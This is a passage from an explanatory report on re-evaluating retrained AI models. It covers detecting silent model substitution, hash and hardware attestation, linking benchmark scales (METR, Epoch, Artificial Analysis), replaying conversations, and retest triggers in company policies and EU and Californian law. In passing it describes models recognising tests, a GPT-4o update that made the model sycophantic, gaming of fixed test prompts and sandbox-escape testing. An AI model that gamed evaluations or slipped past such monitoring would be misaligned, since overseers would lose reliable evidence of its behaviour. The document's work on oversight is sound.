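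Outsiders also have to decide what counts as a change. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which tests services that secretly switch models during a conversation, uses one kind of score to check which model is answering and another to check the exact configuration. The model score is useful for detecting a substitution. The configuration score is useful for checking whether an old safety result still holds, but it also picks up harmless changes in settings.

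None of these methods measures safety. A new filter that blocks only questions about weapons would leave the answer to "x" unchanged, while a harmless software update could set off an alarm. A detector can therefore prompt a safety test but can't replace scheduled ones. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) also notes that border inputs reveal a change from the baseline but don't establish which model the baseline was. If the developer altered the model between its own safety tests and the outsider's first sample, every later check could still find no change.

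A company that wants to hide a change can recognise the test prompts and return the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly. A change that shows up only on the secret prompts would suggest that the company had adapted to the public ones. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which they cite, concludes from its tests that methods relying on outputs alone do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

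### Hashes and hardware attestation

Comparing hashes shows definitely whether a model has changed, because changing a single weight produces a different hash, whereas a detector gives only a probability. The hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash and keeps older deployments available, so an evaluator can record the hash next to a safety result and return to the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offered this, but Replicate shows that it is practical.

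The host itself reports the hash, so a dishonest or careless host could display the right hash and serve other weights. A hash of the weights alone also doesn't cover the system prompt or filters.

Hardware attestation is designed to remove most of the need for trust. The company runs the model inside a protected part of a processor and commits to the weights and configuration at startup. The hardware then certifies a key that signs each answer. An auditor can check the signature against the configuration the testers recorded, without seeing the weights. Since the check doesn't depend on what the model writes, the company can't defeat it by imitating the old model's answers.

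Attestation requires the company's cooperation, an honest initial set-up, suitable hardware and a system for managing keys. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, no such key-management system yet exists for AI services at commercial scale. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, are further from practical use. One such system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

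Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulators, since a company may have a reason to conceal a change from them, and behavioural tests for researchers who mainly want to know whether an update caused a failed replication. Companies could help both groups sooner, and with almost no effort, by listing the exact API name of the version they tested in each system card. Auditors using attestation would still have to decide whether a change matters, because correcting a typo in the system prompt alters the signed configuration just as a month of reinforcement learning does.

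## How evaluation suites are rebuilt without losing the old scale

A developer can compare a retrained model with its predecessor by running both on the same evaluation suite. But every suite eventually stops being useful, and when testers replace it, the new scores are on a different scale. If the model changes at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from retraining. Testers can avoid this by linking the two scales, using tasks that appear in both suites or older models tested on both.

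### Why suites have to change

Once a model passes nearly every task in a suite, its score has hit a ceiling and can't show further improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks, or standard tests, reach this point within years or even months. A suite can also have a floor. If neither the old nor the new version of the model can complete any task, a dangerous capability could grow considerably without changing the score.

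Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can reach on a test. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. If a test marks the right answer wrong on a third of its problems, a perfect model scores only about 67%. Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many models' attempts and concluded that even the pooled score would probably level off below 70%. Errors in the problems may account for part of that limit.

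Models may also have seen the answers to public tasks during training. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, responded to this risk in September by doubling the weight of private tests in its overall index to 40%. OpenAI expects to keep making its test environments more realistic because newer models are better at recognising tests.

### Shared tasks and reference models

The simplest way to link an old suite to a new one is to carry some tasks over unchanged. Suppose a model passes 70% of the old suite, and its retrained successor passes 60% of the new one. The suites share 100 tasks, of which the old version passes 72 and the new version 78. The successor did better on the shared tasks, so its lower overall score probably means that the new suite's other tasks are harder. But the evidence is weak, because even with a correlation of 0.7 between the two versions' results,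 the six-point gain is only 1.8 standard errors. The testers would need about 120 shared tasks for a gain of that size to be statistically significant.

Shared tasks are also the oldest in the new suite, so they are the likeliest to have leaked. If the successor trained on them, it will seem to have improved more than it has. Reference models, which are unchanged older models, avoid this problem because their training ended before the testers wrote the new tasks. The method has four steps:

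1. Choose several reference models whose scores cover a wide range.
2. Run each one on both suites with the same prompt and settings.
3. Fit a line that predicts the new score from the old one.
4. Use the line to convert the retrained model's new score to the old scale.

Say three reference models score 40, 50 and 60 on the old suite and 30, 38 and 46 on the new one. Every ten points on the old suite correspond to eight on the new one, and the line through the three pairs is

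new = 0.8 × old − 2

A retrained model that scores 54 on the new suite would therefore have scored about (54 + 2)/0.8 = 70 on the old one. The developer also has to convert any limits it set on the old scale. If it planned to add safeguards at a score of 65 on the old suite, the equivalent limit on the new one is 50.

The converted score of 70 is an extrapolation, because no reference model scored above 60. If each score has a standard error of one point from run to run, the standard error of a converted score is about 1.6 points at 50 and 2.7 at 70. That calculation assumes the relationship stays a straight line, but it can't do so indefinitely, because the same formula would convert a new score of 80 to an impossible 102.5 on the old suite.

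### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model passes a task. θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, one three units above passes 95%, and one four units above passes 98%. A one-unit gain in ability thus raises the pass rate by 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by three near the ceiling.

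Testers estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the recorded passes and failures. These results don't determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if testers add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every a. Two separate fits can therefore give the same model different abilities. To link two suites, testers first fit the old results, then hold the values for the shared tasks or the reference models fixed while they estimate the values for the new tasks. They can then estimate a retrained model's ability from whichever old or new tasks it has taken.

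Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. In the worked example, this means fitting the line to the log-odds of each score, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the score itself. A new score of 54 then converts to 68.5, not 70, and 80 converts to a plausible 90. The curve fits all three reference models to within about 0.2 points, so testers would need a stronger reference model to find out whether the curve or the straight line is right.

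A more serious failure occurs when one family of models does better on certain tasks than its overall ability would suggest. The formula can't represent this because it gives each model a single ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Retraining can cause the same shift within a family. If a developer trains a model for several more weeks with reinforcement learning on code, a link based on its older models will overstate its general ability whenever the new suite contains more coding tasks.

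Losing a single reference model may do little damage. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates the difficulty of mathematics and coding tasks from 12 models, then repeats the estimate with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.97 or higher on average. But a correlation stays the same if every difficulty shifts by an equal amount, and a link between the old and new scales has to prevent such shifts. Developers also tend to retire their oldest models first, so the scale loses its low end rather than a random part.

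### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR takes the difficulty from human working times, not from the models' results, so in principle it could replace every task and keep the same scale.

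For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks to its evaluation suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 102 unchanged. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran several models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and ran three of those models on the new tasks with both as well. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

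| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | — | 320 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the software seems to have lowered the horizon by 19 minutes, while the new tasks seem to have raised it by 50. The overall rise, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, is small compared with the old 95% interval, which ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The rebuild mainly made the estimate more precise. With 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, the upper limit of the interval fell to about 12 hours.

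No single conversion factor links the two scales. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Progress looks faster when old models score lower and new ones score higher, and METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The result therefore depends on which tasks testers choose, even though human working time looks like an absolute unit.

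Someone who compared a growth rate from 2025 with one from 2026 could mistake the effect of the rebuild for a real acceleration. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, used the updated measurements to argue that progress had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. The rebuild can't explain all of that difference, because horizons on the old suite were already doubling every 109 days from 2024 onwards, or growing about tenfold a year. On the new suite they doubled every 89 days, or grew about 17-fold a year.

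METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. For the trend since 2019, METR therefore combined its old estimates for those three models with new estimates for the rest. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is only weak evidence that the two sets of estimates can be combined, because the earliest points are the same in both versions of the trend.

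In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made every model's curve too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak models, so it also slightly exaggerated growth. Both January figures for Claude Opus 4.5 include the mistake, so they are comparable with each other but not with estimates METR published after 3 March.

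Near the top of the suite, the answer depends heavily on such choices. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. It estimated the rest, and about a fifth of its estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. When it changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, because the better results on short tasks made the curve steeper. So if a developer trained a model to stop making a few careless errors on easy tasks, the model's estimated time horizon could drop by a quarter.

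The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 also fell, by nearly five hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on leaked answers, which would have explained the drop, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks in which the model has to make something run better, a kind of work it is unusually good at.

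By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already called the rebuilt suite nearly saturated, so the extra tasks extended its useful life by only a few months.

Critics had also found weaknesses lower down the scale. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clearly better. This is partly because the intervals were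 compared separately. Both models took largely the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise. But the full width of the interval matters when a decision depends on whether one model has passed a fixed limit.

### Epoch's corrected test and its common scale

Epoch AI finished correcting FrontierMath in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The other 203 problems are the same in both versions, so anyone with per-problem results could use them as shared tasks. Only 31 of the unchanged problems are in the hardest part of the test, so one answer changes the score on that set by about three percentage points.

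Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Epoch's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch also ran a selection of notable older models on the new version and kept the old results online, so readers can look up those models on both scales without relying on a conversion formula.

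Two earlier repairs show when testers have to run a model again. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two of the hardest problems. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five models or settings gained credit. In the other, the problem itself was wrong, so the stored answers were to a different question and Epoch had to run models again on the corrected problem. It reran only models that had scored above 10%, which saved work but meant that weaker models missed a possible gain of two points.

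Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Ho and colleagues fitted their curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model with so few scores does little to link the benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

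On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of ten points. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, a gap of 24 points. With harder tests, the index can therefore keep measuring differences between models that score near the maximum on any one test.

The combined scale also predicts results outside the data used to build it. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. But a test's link to the scale is weakest when the test is new. When almost every model scores near zero, the data fall on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such tests are too high. A developer that relied mainly on a new test would credit its model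 with too much ability. It should wait until some reference models do reasonably well on the test before using the converted scores.

### Artificial Analysis's changing index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests, which the company changes often. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported that the best models scored 50 on version 4.0, released in January 2026, compared with 73 on the previous version.

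Scores fell again as the company made the index harder. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in early August, according to Artificial Analysis, and 51 on version 4.3 in September. A reader who didn't know the version had changed might conclude that an update had badly damaged the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, two points above Claude Opus 5 on the same version but ten points below Claude Opus 5's August score.

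Subtracting a fixed number from the old scores wouldn't solve this. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on version 4.2 and by six on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis had replaced one coding test with a harder one, on which Astra was 19.2 points ahead. That test has a weight of 10%, so it contributes almost two points to Astra's lead. The new index may be the better measure, but a difference between two models on it doesn't convert to a fixed difference on the old one.

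Smaller revisions are easier to interpret. For version 4.1.1, the company replaced the models that graded three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. But because the company made both changes at once, readers can't tell from the published figures which one raised a particular model's score.

Some of the tests have no answer key, so judges compare two models' work. The results produce Elo ratings, as in chess, and a model's rating has meaning only relative to those of other models. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes the rating of one reference model. In its test of office work, GPT-5.5 at medium effort always has 1,000 points. The company also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that later arrivals don't change it. However, the distances between models can still change when only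 the reference model's rating is fixed. When the company changed how it calculates the ratings, the scores shifted, though the order stayed largely the same.

### Replaying real conversations

Linking scores from an old test suite to a new one is harder for propensities than for abilities. An ability scale is based on the assumption that a better model does better on nearly every kind of task, but retraining can make a model more honest with users and also more willing to get around a restriction. A developer would therefore need to link the scores for each tendency separately, and the failures needed to do this may be too rare to count reliably.

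The way developers choose propensity tests can also distort the baseline. OpenAI turns some of the misbehaviour its auditor agents find into fixed tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 500 situations, and testers try each situation once and keep the 100 or so in which it misbehaved. The model failed every test in this new suite when the tests were selected, but it would fail only about 20% of them if run again. A successor that was no safer would therefore appear to have cut the failure rate from 100% to about 20%. To get a usable baseline, the developer has to rerun the current model on the finished suite.

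OpenAI's replay method takes a fixed set of production conversations, removes identifying details and has each model version continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the project's files and a record of the original tool calls and replies. It can therefore respond to calls that the old version never made. The developer can then compare versions conversation by conversation on real user requests.

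The earlier turns of each replayed conversation still come from an older model. A new version inherits that model's plan and mistakes, so the replay measures what it does next but not whether it would have reached the same situation. The results therefore don't reflect a version's ability to avoid trouble early on, and they may miss new kinds of trouble it would get into.

The imitation tools are another weak point because, besides revealing the test, they may reply wrongly and provoke an action that the real tool would not have. If OpenAI replaces the model that imitates the tools with a better one, it also needs to replay the old versions of the tested model with the new imitator, or the change in realism will look like a change in behaviour.

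A fixed set of conversations also becomes less representative as people use the model for longer or different tasks. The developer can add recent conversations, but it should report their results separately until it has run the same model versions on both sets. OpenAI acknowledges that it must keep checking whether results from these simulations predict behaviour in live use.

### A procedure for re-baselining

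These cases support a procedure that a developer can begin while the old suite still works:

1. Freeze the old suite, including its tasks, harness, prompts and grader, and give every later change a version number. Epoch did this even for a larger token budget, which limits how much text a model may process on each problem. It raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, and reran a selection of recent ones.

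2. Keep reference models that can still run. They should include weak and strong models, recent checkpoints from the developer's own family, and some from other developers. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them, which preserved two points that it could not have measured later. Outside testers can use models with open weights, which no company can withdraw from them.

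3. Run both suites in parallel on the reference models, the released version and the next candidate. Change the tasks and the software separately where possible, as METR did in its comparison. Each model takes time, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation. If testers wait until the old suite has reached its ceiling, the strongest models will all have nearly the same old score, and the link will be least certain in the range where new models fall.

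4. Regrade old transcripts with the new grader. This works if the tasks and the conditions of the run haven't changed, and it takes much less computing power than running the models again. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on one physics test in November 2026 after the test's creators improved the grading. Developers should apply improved checks for cheating to old transcripts too, or a new version may look less honest only because the checks have become better at catching it.

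5. Publish both scales, with the version of the suite beside every score. METR has released the data for both of its suites, so others can recalculate the trend. A converted score should come with its uncertainty and a note if it lies outside the range of the reference models.

If the reference models give widely different conversions between the old and new scales, the developer shouldn't publish a conversion. It can still run both the previous and new model versions on the new suite and use those scores as a fresh baseline. That is enough to detect what the latest round of training changed, but a slow decline across earlier versions will be visible only on the old suite. The developer therefore has to keep running the old suite for as long as its scores can still fall.

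## Rules on when a retrained model must be tested again

Companies and lawmakers have written rules on when a retrained model must be tested again. The triggers include a certain amount of extra training, a fixed date, a planned release or a sign that the model has changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the voluntary policies of twelve companies and finds commitments on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of them, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The first policies gave exact numbers, but the companies have since dropped most of them.

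### The early intervals

Compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Effective compute also counts improvements in method, so a developer that does twice as many calculations and gets 1.5 times as much out of each has tripled its effective compute. The early policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used effective compute to decide when a test was due. All four versions in the table are no longer in force.

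| Policy | Growth in effective compute that required a test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains |

OpenAI promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Leaving aside the time limits, a sixteenfold increase in effective compute would require four tests under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's.

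Those limits existed because compute is a poor measure of small updates. If each update adds 0.1% of the compute originally spent on a model, it takes 1,000 updates to double the total. At that rate, a developer could retrain a model every week for 19 years without reaching even OpenAI's trigger.

OpenAI's policy relied on testing the final model before release, while Anthropic's allowed the developer to release a model last tested at an earlier stage, as long as the result had left enough room for the model's capabilities to grow. People who preferred Anthropic's approach argued that a thorough test of a recent checkpoint is worth more than a rushed test of the final model. This is reasonable if the checkpoint lacks only the last tenth of pre-training, but less so if it lacks the last third of post-training, which can change a model's behaviour far more.

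### How large a safety buffer has to be

The safety buffer is the gap between a developer's alert threshold and the higher level it considers dangerous. The gap is meant to be wide enough that a model just under the threshold at one test can't reach the dangerous level before the next. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the buffer at six times effective compute, with a test at every fourfold increase. When the next test was due, a model that had narrowly passed the last one would therefore still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

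For a capability that doubles at a steady rate, the buffer has to be at least

buffer = 2^((t + r)/D)

where t is the time between tests, r is the time the developer needs to finish a test and add safeguards, and D is the doubling time. If time horizons double every four months and the developer tests every six, the horizon can grow by 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times, between tests. Allowing another month for r raises this to 3.4 times.

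Suppose a developer's safeguards would be inadequate for a model with a time horizon of 48 hours. Dividing by a buffer of 2.8 gives an alert threshold of 17 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the developer couldn't be sure whether its model had passed the threshold. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the horizon could grow about fourfold in six months, and the alert threshold would have to be 12 hours.

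Developers need a further margin for measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of METR's interval was about 2.25 times the estimate. With an interval that wide, a developer that wanted to keep the upper limit below 17 hours would have to act once the estimate reached about 7.5 hours.

This reasoning works for capabilities because they mostly grow, and past growth gives some idea of how fast. A propensity such as obeying restrictions has no comparable trend and can change sharply in either direction within a training run, so a low failure rate at the last test doesn't guarantee that a dangerous rate is far off.

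### What the companies' frameworks now require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced its 2023 rules in April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" capability, and during development as well for one with a "Critical" capability. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But OpenAI can't know that an increase is unexpectedly large without some kind of test. That wording also doesn't cover an update that changes only a model's behaviour, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

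The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan to handle frequent updates with automated tests that keep pace with development, supplemented by in-depth reviews. OpenAI also planned to reopen an assessment when new data emerged. By August 2026, the company was rewriting its risk framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

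OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its obligations under European and Californian law. Models go through a set of automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a higher risk tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. However, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which has the same effect as a safety margin.

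The part most relevant to retraining is the written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, which must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A new round of reinforcement learning could be such a condition, but it triggers a retest only if OpenAI lists it there. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI expects monitoring after deployment to work better than testing before it, so an update that made a model more manipulative might reach users before anyone measured the change.

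Anthropic's current policy, version 3.0, took effect in February 2026 and centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. Outsiders can check a report's date more easily than a multiple of effective compute, but a new report can rely on old results, so its date doesn't show when the model was last tested. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, has no fixed multiple either. It keeps the buffer by using early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

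### Reviews during training and between stages

All of these rules focus on models approaching release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its requirements to models still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

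Under the guidelines, retraining triggers a review, whereas a rule based on compute intervals would do so only by coincidence. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends tracking how often a model recognises tests and blocking further progress if the rate exceeds a limit. It also recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the sandboxes that will contain later checkpoints. These attacks test whether earlier evidence that a sandbox is secure still holds, which a model's own scores don't reveal. A sandbox that contained an April checkpoint may not contain a more capable one from June, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

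According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Those responsible for the run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade other models. Without such records, a developer that found a fault in one checkpoint wouldn't know which other models to retest.

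The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. For the later stages, OpenAI described a system of gates on 18 November 2026. A model starts in research, moves to internal deployment when employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well aligned the model is. OpenAI says that after research, staff give the model access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code, so safety depends more on alignment and system-level controls.

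A gate ensures that someone reviews a model before access to it widens. It is less useful after release, because updating a model's weights doesn't move it to another stage. OpenAI publishes safety results for some of these updates, but the rule as stated doesn't specify which tests each update needs.

### European and Californian law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter has two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose. The Code's examples include "time, training compute, development stages, user access". Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before first putting a model on the market, and again if they have reason to think their justification for accepting its risks has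 been "materially undermined".

The Code lists further post-training among the things that can materially change a model's capabilities or propensities. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish a new assessment and update its report to regulators before releasing the change. It also has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed. The Code's retesting duty is the clearest in any of these rules, and it covers behaviour as well as ability. Its weak point is the word "materially". Abraham and Bucknall object that European rules rarely tie such terms to a measurable change in behaviour.

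A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. The developer must show that the new model has no materially different ways to cause harm, scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that are likely to raise the risk materially. It then doesn't need independent outside evaluators. This makes sense for a slightly smaller copy of a tested model. But the comparison is only as sensitive as the benchmarks, and in Latif and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, one safety suite showed no clear change between two checkpoints while another showed twice as many unsafe answers.

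A separate EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company generally takes on the duties of a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵, far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses. The threshold determines who is legally responsible, not how risky the modification is. The original developer's own retraining doesn't create a new model under the guidelines, so the developer's existing duties continue.

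California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The largest developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and their published frameworks must explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. Outsiders can therefore compare the definitions and hold each company to its own, but a company can define the term so narrowly that few updates qualify. The Act also requires the largest developers to send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These reporting requirements don't specify which tests a developer must repeat.

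### Medical software approved with its future updates

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the protocol for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. For software that learns from data, the protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users.

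For example, the plan for a program that detects a disease in scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that the program still finds at least 90% of cases in a fresh set of images. If an update meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. The plan doesn't cover an update that finds only 88% of cases, or one that adds detection of a second disease.

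The manufacturer tests every update against a pass mark that the regulator agreed to before there was a new version to sell. For routine updates, a developer of language models could similarly commit in advance to a list of tests, the largest acceptable loss on each, and a return to the old weights if an update fails. Such a plan would suit an update meant to improve formatting or add a language much better than a long reinforcement-learning run, because a plan has to describe the expected changes and the developer often doesn't know what the run will teach the model. The pass marks also need a fixed baseline, or the gradual decline in Feng and colleagues' simulations could happen within an approved plan.

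### Triggers based on behaviour, and waiting periods

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. A capability trigger requires the developer to fully re-evaluate a model if its score on a benchmark suite changes by more than a set amount, its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a dangerous capability appears for the first time. A drift trigger requires new documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated distance. A component trigger requires the developer to log and disclose, within a fixed period, changes to components such as the system prompt, filters, tools or the computing power spent on each answer.

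With separate duties, a developer does not have to spend a month testing a model after rewording a prompt. The numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and setting real ones requires deciding which behaviours matter. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could optimise for the fixed prompts while the model's behaviour drifts on others. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving outside testers secret ones, which would reduce the problem without removing it. The proposal works best for models that a company hosts itself, since anyone can modify a model whose weights are public.

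Other proposals would make developers wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that nobody should use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer files its hash with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because faults that emerge in long tasks or among groups of agents take longer to find. The rule would apply to a whole model family once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait.

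The effect of a waiting period depends on which checkpoint starts it. If it starts at the first checkpoint in a run, a developer can finish the wait before most of the training has happened. Starting it only at the final checkpoint avoids this, but every late correction then restarts the wait, which discourages corrections. Starting it at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the deployed one reopens the argument over what counts as a material change. Developers can file each checkpoint's hash to establish which weights have completed the waiting period. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because developers would otherwise submit fewer checkpoints for testing. An auditor could also release a named checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a developer needs a patched model to counter a harmful one.

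Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days. If time horizons double every four months, a model held for 14 days has about 92% of the newest model's horizon, and one held for 90 days has about 60%. The longer wait would therefore put a company much further behind its competitors if it acted alone, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law.

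### Which evidence survives an update

Whatever the trigger, a developer rarely repeats everything, so it has to argue that some old results still apply. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines arguments of this type. A result is "projectible" if there are good grounds for extending it to a particular set of unobserved cases. The paper's central principle is

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

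There may be good grounds for each of two inferences, C₁ and C₂, but not for the conclusion reached by chaining them together. The paper's main case is legal research, and it includes a real example in which vendors advertised tools as free of invented content because of how they were built. A later evaluation found invented content in more than 17% of queries.

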